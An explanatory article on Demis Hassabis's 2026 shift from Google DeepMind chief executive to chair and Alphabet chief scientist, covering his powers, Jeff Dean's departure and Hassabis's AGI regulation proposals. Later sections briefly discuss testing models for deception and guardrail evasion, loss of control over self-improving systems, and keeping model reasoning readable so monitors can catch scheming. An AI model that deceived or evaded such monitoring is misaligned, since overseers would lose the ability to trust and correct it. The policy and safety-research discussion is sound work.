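# Demis Hassabis as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet

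## What was announced on 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair. He also took a newly created post as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug-design company. Hassabis, a London-born AI researcher, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it for sixteen years, through its sale to Google and a later merger that gave it the name Google DeepMind. On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company.

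### Hassabis, DeepMind and Gemini

Hassabis took degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind, according to The Next Web. His co-founders were Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. The laboratory's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human abilities across the full range of mental tasks. Definitions differ, mostly over how much a system must be able to do, and Hassabis's is more demanding than most. Hassabis (2023) recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that many people thought the idea was science fiction when DeepMind began.

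Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for around $650 million according to Cai's Reuters report of 5 August, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Hassabis continued to run the laboratory from London. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a few years later its researchers produced AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

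For years DeepMind was one of two AI laboratories at Google, and the two worked separately. Dean, who joined Google in 1999, had co-founded the other, Google Brain, in the United States in 2011. Google was unprepared when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge.

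The merged unit builds the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models and the app of the same name built on them. The app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. Gemini models also power AI features in Google Search, and developers and businesses use them in their own products.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running Google DeepMind in August, had worked with Hassabis for more than thirteen years. He started DeepMind's deep-learning team and became chief technology officer. Google co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement to help with the company's AI work. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article drawing on interviews with current and former staff, quotes a DeepMind engineer who described Brin as "incredibly hands-on".

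### The chief executive's job from 2023

The job Hassabis gave up had grown a good deal since he took it on. *Google DeepMind*, the April 2023 staff announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, says that his task at the merger was to "lead the development of our most capable and responsible general AI systems". Two other people were responsible for large parts of the technical direction from the start. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai rather than Hassabis, and led the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models (models that handle images and sound as well as text). Kavukcuoglu led a new Scientific Board that oversaw the unit's research progress and direction.

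A year later, in April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building models in Google Research, a separate division, would join Google DeepMind. He wanted the work that used the most computing power in one place, with a single point of contact for the product divisions that needed the models. The Responsible AI teams from Google Research also moved, to be closer to the people building the models. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

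In October 2024, Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, placed the team behind the Gemini app under Hassabis, reasoning that new models would reach the app faster and researchers would learn from its users sooner. From then on, Hassabis, based in London, was responsible for basic research, the training of Google's main models, part of its work on responsible AI, and an app that competed directly with ChatGPT, while also running a drug-design company.

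### The two memos

Google published the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff on 5 August. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai presented the new arrangement as a way to keep Google at the frontier of AI and to shape "the future of AGI and science". The frontier here means the best general performance available at the time.

Kavukcuoglu took on the first of these aims. He became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai and in charge of Gemini model development, what Pichai called "Frontier AI research", and the Gemini app and developer teams. That list covers nearly everything the chief executive had taken on since 2023. It omits the Responsible AI teams, which were already part of the unit and presumably stayed there. Kavukcuoglu also remained Google's chief AI architect. In his own memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis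 is stepping aside*, he said his main concern was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap".

Kavukcuoglu had reported directly to Pichai since June 2025, when Pichai made him chief AI architect and a senior vice president, but he had also continued to report to Hassabis as the laboratory's chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). After 5 August 2026 he reported only to Pichai. Nobody took over the title of chief executive, so Google DeepMind now has a chair and a senior vice president instead of a chief executive.

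Pichai's memo describes Hassabis's new role under the heading "AGI and science". Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements, and that the two of them had long been discussing a role in which he could "put his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". The memo names Hassabis chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and confirms that he will keep leading Isomorphic Labs. It adds that he will stay in close contact with Kavukcuoglu and the teams, "advising across models and research". Pichai attached no project, team or budget to these roles. The only science mentioned under the heading is the title of chief scientist and the job at Isomorphic.

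In his memo to staff, Hassabis wrote that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities". He would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from the London office, and give more of his time to Isomorphic. Neither memo states whom he reports to in the new posts, and the titles alone do not establish what he can decide.

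### Dean's departure and Discovery Loop

Pichai also announced, at the end of his memo, that Dean was leaving Google after 27 years to found a company with Sanjay Ghemawat. The two had worked together for more than two decades on the systems that Google's services run on. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, went with them, though Pichai did not name either of them in the memo.

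The loss of Vinyals mattered about as much to Gemini as the loss of Dean. Cai reported that the two had led its development with Noam Shazeer until shortly before the announcement. Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, so all three were now gone, and the flagship version of the latest Gemini model was already late.

The new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research. According to GeekWire, its software is meant to propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the process thousands of times. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. Dean told the New York Times that outside Google the founders might make decisions that did not serve the company's purest financial interests.

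Google became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply the company's computing power for at least the first year and to collaborate with it on research into machine-learning systems. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet was among the other investors, though Dean did not say how much each investor contributed.

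A Google spokesperson said that Dean's exit was not connected with the change in Hassabis's job and that the two moves merely fell on the same day, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Alphabet gave Reuters no details of what had prompted the moves or why they coincided. Dean's and Pichai's accounts give the spokesperson some support. Dean told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks, whereas Pichai described his talks with Hassabis as long-running. If both are right, the two decisions began separately. They could still have affected each other's timing, since Google chose when to announce Hassabis's new role and Pichai put both pieces of news in one memo, but outsiders have no good way to check.

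### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Cai reported that Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news, while Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune's report that afternoon, put the fall at around 5%. The two figures are probably from different times of day. 刘 and 吕 (2026), in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the shares were down more than 5% at one point and closed down a little over 4%, taking more than $180 billion off Alphabet's market value.

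It is tempting to read the fall as the market's verdict on Hassabis stepping back, but the figure cannot bear that reading. Write the day's change in the share price as

r = m + h + d + x

where m is the change that Alphabet would have seen anyway from the movement of the wider market, h is the effect of the news about Hassabis, d is the effect of the four departures, and x is everything else that investors learned that day. Anyone can look up r, which was about −4%. A rough value for m is also available. The S&P 500 lost 0.2% that day and the Nasdaq composite 0.8%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/5/2026* (2026). Taking the larger of these for m leaves about −3.2% for h, d and x together.

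One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so the arithmetic can't separate these effects. If x is zero, the Hassabis news might have lowered the share price by 3% and the departures by 0.2%. Or investors might have welcomed the change in leadership, raising the price by 1%, while the loss of Dean and the others lowered it by 4.2%. The second case is more plausible than it sounds. A source told Cai that senior leaders in Google Cloud, the company's main source of AI revenue, cheered Kavukcuoglu's takeover, and some investors may have felt the same way.

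We can't assume that x is zero either. Reuters' *Stocks mixed with Nasdaq down; US oil eases on Iran talks* (2026) attributed the Nasdaq's fall to SpaceX and the chipmaker AMD, and SpaceX's shares had fallen after it raised its spending on AI. Alphabet was also spending very heavily on AI, so the same worry may have affected its shares. Economists who study how share prices respond to announcements usually deal with this by averaging over many similar announcements at many companies, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, but here there is only one announcement.

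Minute-by-minute prices would not help much either. Nolan reports that the news of Dean's departure broke minutes after staff heard about Hassabis, and anyone who read Pichai's memo to the end learned of both at once. Commentators disagreed about which item mattered. Peers wrote in The Information, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, that the day's news did not mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory in practice. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that the loss of the four founders of Discovery Loop would "leave a mark for some time".

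### Two accounts of the change

Nolan reported that staff in DeepMind's London office asked whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. A Google spokesperson described an expanded role devoted to science and long-term strategy. Some press coverage has since said that Hassabis lost operating control because senior people at Google were dissatisfied with the models or with his leadership, while other coverage has said that he gave it up because he preferred to work on AGI strategy and science.

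## What the chair and chief scientist titles allow Hassabis to decide

Whether the August change was a promotion or a demotion depends partly on what Hassabis can still decide. He seems to have very little say at Google DeepMind. Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* reports that a Google spokesperson told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the unit's major decisions. If the two men disagree on one, Kavukcuoglu's choice stands unless Pichai overrules him. The spokesperson did not explain which decisions count as major, but smaller ones are even less likely to be Hassabis's to make, because he gave up day-to-day operations.

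Hassabis can still advise, and advice from a Nobel laureate who co-founded the laboratory may carry a lot of weight. But an adviser has to persuade colleagues who disagree and cannot overrule them. The titles "chair" and "chief scientist" can each come with the power to decide or only to advise, depending on the organisation.

### Chair of a unit and chair of a board

"Chair" usually means the person who leads a company's board of directors, which is legally responsible for the company. Alphabet's board oversees management, evaluates strategy and selects the chief executive, according to the company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. Its chair is John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, whose job includes developing the board's agendas, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* to shareholders. A chair of this kind can matter a great deal because the board can replace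 the chief executive, although the directors hold that power jointly.

Hassabis chairs a unit inside a company, and a unit does not need a board. There appears to be no public record of one at Google DeepMind, and Pichai's memo mentions no board, other members or meetings for Hassabis to lead. The title of chair has no fixed legal meaning in this setting, so its powers are whatever Pichai has granted. The only one Pichai has described publicly is advising Kavukcuoglu and the teams.

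As of April 2026, Hassabis was not on Alphabet's board, whose ten directors included Pichai and Google's co-founders, Brin and Larry Page. He was also not one of the company's five executive officers. He was still chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time, so the August change cannot be the reason he held neither position. A current employee such as Hassabis could replace Hennessy as chair of Alphabet's board only if two-thirds of the disinterested directors (those with no personal stake in the matter) approved.

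DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Hassabis and his co-founders started in 2010, has its own board. In November 2025 Companies House, the UK's company register, listed two directors: Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin, and Kenneth Yi, an attorney at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Bohan was still approving the company's filings on 28 July 2026, when it reported how quickly it pays its suppliers (DeepMind, 2026). Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, the day Yi joined the board. Hassabis then ran the laboratory for more than twelve years without a seat on that board.

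Pichai could create a chair of Google DeepMind without changing the board of DeepMind, the British company, because the company's directors do not run the laboratory. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, which covers 2024, they stated that they delegate operational decisions to management and that other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. The company earns its revenue, £1,325 million in 2024, by selling research and development to the rest of the group, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. The directors added that the 2023 merger with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". Pichai could merge the two laboratories without changing the company because Google DeepMind and the British company are not the same thing.

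Even if Hassabis rejoined the British company's board as its chair, which Google has not announced, the position would give him little security. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, the UK's default rules for companies of this type, let the directors choose who chairs their meetings and end the appointment at any time. According to Companies House records, a parent company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, has the right to appoint and remove those directors, and Yi, but not Hassabis, was also one of the parent's two directors in early 2025.

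### Chief scientist of Alphabet

The authority of a chief scientist varies even more between companies. Some direct laboratories, which means they hire researchers, control a budget, and start and stop projects. Others have a small staff and advise the people who do those things. The difference shows when a chief scientist wants a project and the head of the relevant laboratory does not. A chief scientist who directs the laboratory can order the work to go ahead, while an adviser has to persuade the laboratory's head.

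Google's statements suggest that the post is advisory. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports and would explore research and strategy related to the effects of AGI on society. The head of a very large organisation may also have only six or seven direct reports, each with thousands of staff below them. For Hassabis to oversee that many people, some of his direct reports would have to be heads of laboratories, but Alphabet's main AI laboratories are under other executives. Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, and Pichai put Google Research under James Manyika, another senior vice president, in 2023. Hassabis does run Isomorphic, but as its chief executive, a job he held before he became Alphabet's chief scientist.

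Google DeepMind has teams that apply AI to scientific problems, as AlphaFold's developers did, but Pichai did not mention them when he listed what Kavukcuoglu would oversee. They seem likely to stay under Kavukcuoglu, because he leads the whole unit and has the final say in it. Hassabis's new title could suggest that they would follow him instead, and neither memo rules this out.

Google did not immediately share its plans for the teams that worked under Dean and Vinyals, or for their projects. Three sources told Cai that staff reporting to some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research not directly related to training Gemini. A chief scientist who directed laboratories would have been an obvious person to take them on.

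The Alphabet title is new, so Hassabis has no predecessor whose powers could serve as a guide to his own. Alphabet owns several businesses besides Google, and its chief scientist could in principle advise all of them. But Google has not described any authority over those businesses, and the work it has described is mostly with Pichai, on what Hassabis called "strategic and global AGI matters". Regular access to Pichai may well be the most valuable part of the job, since Pichai can decide almost anything at Google. Hassabis's influence as chief scientist therefore depends heavily on how often Pichai agrees with him.

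### Google DeepMind without a chief executive

The unit that Hassabis chairs also changed in August. According to Axios, some employees saw Kavukcuoglu's lower-sounding title, senior vice president, as a further loss of influence for the once-independent laboratory. The rank is not junior, since Alphabet's chief financial officer and Google's chief business officer also hold it. But it suggests running part of a larger company, whereas a chief executive normally runs something that could stand alone.

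A second change makes that reading more plausible. At a meeting of the whole unit on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams were moving out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate reporting structure, two sources told Cai. Google has not said which teams, and it declined to answer Reuters' questions about structural changes. If they included communications or public policy, Hassabis would have to rely on staff who answer to corporate managers when he wants to campaign on AGI. The effect on him would be small if only, say, the people who run the offices were moved.

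Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that not replacing Hassabis as chief executive meant the rest of Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. The spokesperson said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain based in London.

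The engineers and the spokesperson may both be right, because they were talking about somewhat different things. A laboratory can choose its own research while losing control of its support staff, and most of its leaders can live in London while the person with the final say works in California. "Research autonomy" could also mean either that Kavukcuoglu chooses the unit's research without interference from Google's product divisions, or that researchers under him can pursue projects with no use in Gemini. The first could be true even if the laboratory became much narrower. A fair way to test the second would be to see what happens to the research groups that Dean and Vinyals left behind. Neither kind of autonomy would belong to Hassabis, since the spokesperson placed it under Kavukcuoglu.

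### Jeff Dean's change of post in 2023

Google had already moved one AI leader, Jeff Dean, from management to a chief scientist post. Dean led the company's AI and research work until the 2023 merger, when the Brain team went to Hassabis and the rest of Google Research went to Manyika. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Dean would leave management and not oversee large teams. Pichai publicly called the new post an "elevated role".

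A chief scientist can evidently shape Google's most important product without a large staff. Dean lost his organisation, but he kept direct access to Pichai and a say in the direction of Google's AI research, and he worked on the Gemini models. Cai reported that Gemini, led by Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, largely caught up with rival models in November 2025.

Dean's move is the best precedent for Hassabis's new position, and it is mildly encouraging for him. Like Dean, Hassabis gave up a large organisation, received a scientific title and kept close contact with Pichai. But Dean's influence on Gemini seems to have come mainly from his role in the project rather than his title, and Pichai has not announced an equivalent project for Hassabis. Advising "across models and research" is a broader role than leading one series of models, but it gives him nothing to run. Hassabis also lacks the explicit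 reporting line to Pichai that Dean had.

Hassabis still runs a company, Isomorphic, which is one advantage Dean did not have. Dean's influence may also have faded by the end. The Information reported talk inside Google that he had become less central to Gemini, although employees still revered him. If that is accurate, it happened while his title stayed the same, so a title alone may not show how much influence someone has.

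Hassabis's post as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is different from the one Dean held. Dean was Google's chief scientist, and in that role he was chief scientist to both Google Research and Google DeepMind, as Pichai and Hassabis explained at the time. News reports often called him only chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Pichai did not name anyone in his memo to take over Dean's post.

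### Who would make five particular decisions

The table uses concrete cases to show the limits of the two titles. "On record" means the point comes from a statement by Google or Alphabet, or from a named news report. "Inferred" means it follows, with varying certainty, from reporting lines and past practice.

| Decision | Who probably decides | Hassabis's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a Gemini release | Kavukcuoglu | Advises | On record, if a delay counts as a major decision |
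| Move TPUs to science projects | Kavukcuoglu inside the unit, Pichai between divisions | Argues for it | Inferred |
| Accept a defence contract | Pichai and Google's corporate leadership | May advise | Google's signing of the 2026 deal is on record; who decided is inferred |
| Sign a public statement on AI policy | Hassabis for himself, Pichai or a corporate officer for the company | Signs in his own name | Inferred |
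| Start an Isomorphic drug trial | Hassabis | Decides, with regulators' permission | His post is on record; his authority over trials is inferred |

Gemini is the clearest case. Kavukcuoglu leads model development and has the final say on major decisions, which surely include postponing a flagship model. Pichai could presumably overrule him. Hassabis could urge a delay, for example if he thought a model was unsafe, but Google has not announced that the chair has any power to block a release.

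Who allocates TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself, is less clear. Google does not have enough of them, and its model builders compete for them with Google Cloud, which rents computing power to customers. A source told Cai that senior people in Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their tensions with DeepMind over the chips. This suggests that the head of Google DeepMind at least negotiates over the unit's share. Kavukcuoglu probably decides how to divide that share between Gemini and science. If Hassabis wanted more chips for science than Kavukcuoglu would give, he would have to ask Pichai.

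Someone without a management post can still affect this kind of decision. Brin holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources said that he had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources toward particular areas, such as AI that improves itself without human help. Hassabis could try something similar, but his position is weaker because Brin co-founded the whole company and sits on Alphabet's board.

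Defence contracts were probably outside Hassabis's control even before August. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed an open letter to Pichai opposing the deal, according to Nolan. They evidently believed that Pichai was the person who could reverse it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over the deal, said that months of internal advocacy had failed and that he had tried to enlist Dean, then Google's chief scientist. It is unclear whether Dean helped, so the episode is only weak evidence of what a chief scientist can achieve. Still, a chair with an advisory role probably could not stop a contract that Pichai wanted.

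Hassabis can presumably sign an open letter as an individual, as scientists often do, though an employer may object. In December 2025, he signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) for the company as its chief executive. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, also signed the agreement, which covers AI opportunities and security. A similar agreement today would include promises about models and staff that Kavukcuoglu runs, so Hassabis would probably need Kavukcuoglu's consent or Pichai's, even if he signed it as chair.

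He would also have to work with Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs and chief legal officer. Walker oversees the teams that handle government and regulatory affairs and responsible AI development, according to Alphabet. That work overlaps considerably with "strategic and global AGI matters", and Google has not explained where Walker's responsibility ends and Hassabis's begins.

Isomorphic is the only one of the five cases where Hassabis probably makes the decision himself. As its chief executive, he would normally decide when a drug is ready for a first trial in people, although the company's board may want to approve the spending and medicines regulators have to authorise the trial. He already had that job, and neither of his new titles adds to this power.

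## His work on AGI strategy and its effects on society

Apart from running Isomorphic, Hassabis's main task in his new job is what Pichai called "shaping the future of AGI". He started this work before August, while he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind, and made his most detailed proposals then.

### The speech of May 2026

On 19 May 2026, Hassabis closed the main presentation at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. After two hours of announcements about search, smart glasses and video tools, he told the audience, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." The singularity usually means the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development, perhaps faster than people can understand or control.

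Hassabis told Semafor a few hours later that there had been some debate about ending the show that way, and he had wanted to be "authentic" about his thinking. He used the word in a milder sense than most people do, to mean "the era that we're in", so the remark describes the present and commits him to very little. He thought this era was just beginning, because AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) had started to be useful and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

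At a talk hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with them.

### The July proposals

On 14 July Hassabis explained how he thought such regulation should work in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, although Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) described it as a personal manifesto. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories.

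The subject had taken on some urgency in June, when the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

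His argument in the essay runs roughly as follows. AGI is probably only a few years away. The laboratories are in a commercial and geopolitical race, and their models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. Experts disagree about what will happen next. When the stakes are high and the uncertainty is this large, he concludes, the sensible course is "cautious optimism", and that requires more time and care than the race now allows. He then makes these proposals:

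1. The US would set up a standards body for frontier AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street firms under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. A model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. Weaker models, for example from startups and universities, would be exempt.
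3. The body would encourage companies with frontier models to publish technical details, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.
4. Companies would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.
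5. The tests would measure dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. They could also look for deception, for attempts to get around safety guardrails, and for reasoning that people cannot read.
6. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months to begin with. It would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not tune their models to pass.
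7. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories.
8. Other countries would, he hoped, build on the American system and agree on shared standards.

Hassabis added in his Axios interview that independent members should make up a majority of the board. This matters because the industry would be funding the body that tests it. The secret tests would also reduce companies' influence over what the body measured.

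The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring for the voluntary stage, when an AI company that expected bad results could stay out. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires most of them to belong to it. Hassabis thinks the frontier label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", which might attract a company with good results to show. Avoiding what happened to Anthropic in June is probably a stronger incentive, and it would also apply to companies with worse results.

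A larger gap concerns what companies do with a model before they release it. A laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to help build the next one, and a test 30 days before release would come too late to catch problems that arose during that time. Hassabis lists control of "recursively self-improving systems" among the coming challenges. The slowdown in his seventh proposal could cover internal work because it applies to development, but he does not explain who could call for one, on what evidence, or what would happen to a company that refused.

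Downloadable models also pose a problem for the plan. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities. A US rule could stop American companies from selling services built on such a model, but it would do much less to stop someone from downloading the model from a server abroad.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already called for binding regulation by a government agency that could block unsafe models, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. He and Hassabis both want the US government to regulate their industry, and they differ mainly over who should hold the authority.

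### Support for a slower pace

Hassabis's first notable intervention after he changed jobs was a response to Amodei. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call.

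Hassabis joined Musk and Altman in backing Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. He wrote on X that the "direction is correct" and that the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). His endorsement leaves most of the practical questions open, such as whether a delay should last two weeks or a year, and whether the laboratories or a government should decide when it ends. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the leading companies would go in imposing new limits.

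Hassabis's post did not commit Google to anything, since Kavukcuoglu now made the decisions about Gemini releases. It may still have had some effect, because Google would look inconsistent if it lobbied hard against a slowdown that Alphabet's chief scientist had endorsed.

### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI and its effects on society. Its three directors are Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, is also the managing editor, so he is presumably more involved than Hassabis in what the institute publishes.

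The directors wrote the introductory essay together. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that they concede today's AI gets some simple things wrong but expect developers to fix this soon. Their stated concerns are cyberattacks, biological risks and a possible loss of control over systems that improve themselves. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that they said they created the institute because society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on these problems.

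The DeepMind Institute published four other essays at the launch. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies that might soften the economic disruption from advanced AI. Stephen Cave drew on twentieth-century history to argue for humbler, more pragmatic utopian thinking. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote about how to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. The fourth essay was Hassabis's framework from July, which he had already published on X, so his only new writing for the launch was his share of the introduction.

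The institute has no organisational independence from Google. All three directors hold senior posts at the company, the institute's website is part of DeepMind's own, and *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), on the French technology site Developpez, describes it as a think tank inside the company. Its disclaimer states that the essays reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". This gives the authors room to disagree with Google, and also means that Google need not follow their recommendations.

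Shah and Dragan made some use of their editorial freedom. Many current models work through a problem in written steps, which people can monitor for signs of scheming or deception. Newer designs can do more of this work without writing it down. Shah and Dragan suggest that developers might limit "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace. Alternatively, regulators could make developers show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor, according to Sizov (2026), for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Either rule could hold back Google's models as well as its competitors'. Criticising a particular decision by Google, such as the Pentagon contract, would be a harder test of editorial freedom, and none of the launch essays appears to do that.

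Legg discussed Amodei's proposal with the Financial Times when the institute opened, saying that slowing the release of frontier models, without pausing it, was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". His response was a little less enthusiastic than Hassabis's post, and he did not commit Google to a slowdown either.

### How his forecast has moved

In October Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that AGI might be two to three years away. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) compared this with his earlier estimates. His May forecast also appears in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

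| When he spoke | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| May 2026 | Four years, or even sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In July and August he gave no dates, only the phrases "a few short years away" and "close at hand".

The change is larger than it may look. With no new information, the ten months after December would have shortened Hassabis's range to roughly four to nine years by October. Instead, he gave a range that ends about a year before that one begins.

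Some of the movement in his dates may come from loose wording in interviews. Saying that AGI *could* arrive in four years is a weaker claim than saying that it probably will. He also had a reason to stress the early dates, since he acknowledged in May that he was using a more urgent tone to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. That doesn't mean he was insincere, but he may mention the early end of his range more often than the late end.

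He did give technical reasons for the change. In May he described agents as a "practice run" for AGI, and the forecast reflected his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach. But in April he had told the startup investor Y Combinator that models still lacked important abilities. They did not keep learning from experience as people do, their memory was unreliable, and they could solve a hard mathematical problem and then get some elementary logic wrong. His October forecast implies that developers will fix all of these problems by the end of 2029.

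### The Einstein test

Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI. Developers would give a system only the knowledge that people had in the early 1900s and see whether it could reach the results that Albert Einstein published in 1905. That year Einstein argued that light comes in small packets of energy, explained that tiny particles jitter in water because molecules strike them, and worked out special relativity and the equivalence of mass and energy.

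Special relativity is a good illustration of how much the test demands. Einstein started from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light, *c*. Suppose that one observer sees an event at time *t* and position *x*, and that a second observer is moving past at speed *v*. The second observer's time for the event is then

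t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Because *x* appears in the formula, two events in different places can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Joseph Larmor and Hendrik Lorentz had both published versions of these equations by 1904, before Einstein did. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical convenience and kept the ether, the invisible medium that physicists thought carried light. Einstein dropped the ether and took t′ to be the time that a moving clock shows.

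A system given everything published up to 1904 would therefore already have the formula. It would need to notice that the usual idea of time was the problem, which is quite different from solving a problem someone else has stated. With an earlier cutoff it would also have to find the formula, so the difficulty of the test depends a good deal on the exact year.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is stricter than most, partly because almost every human being would fail it. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Since one human brain produced special relativity, he can reasonably include the ability to make such a discovery.

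The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail for lack of material rather than ability. Later knowledge could also enter through the notes in a modern reprint or through the examiner's questions. Asking whether two observers must agree about what is simultaneous, for example, gives away much of the answer.

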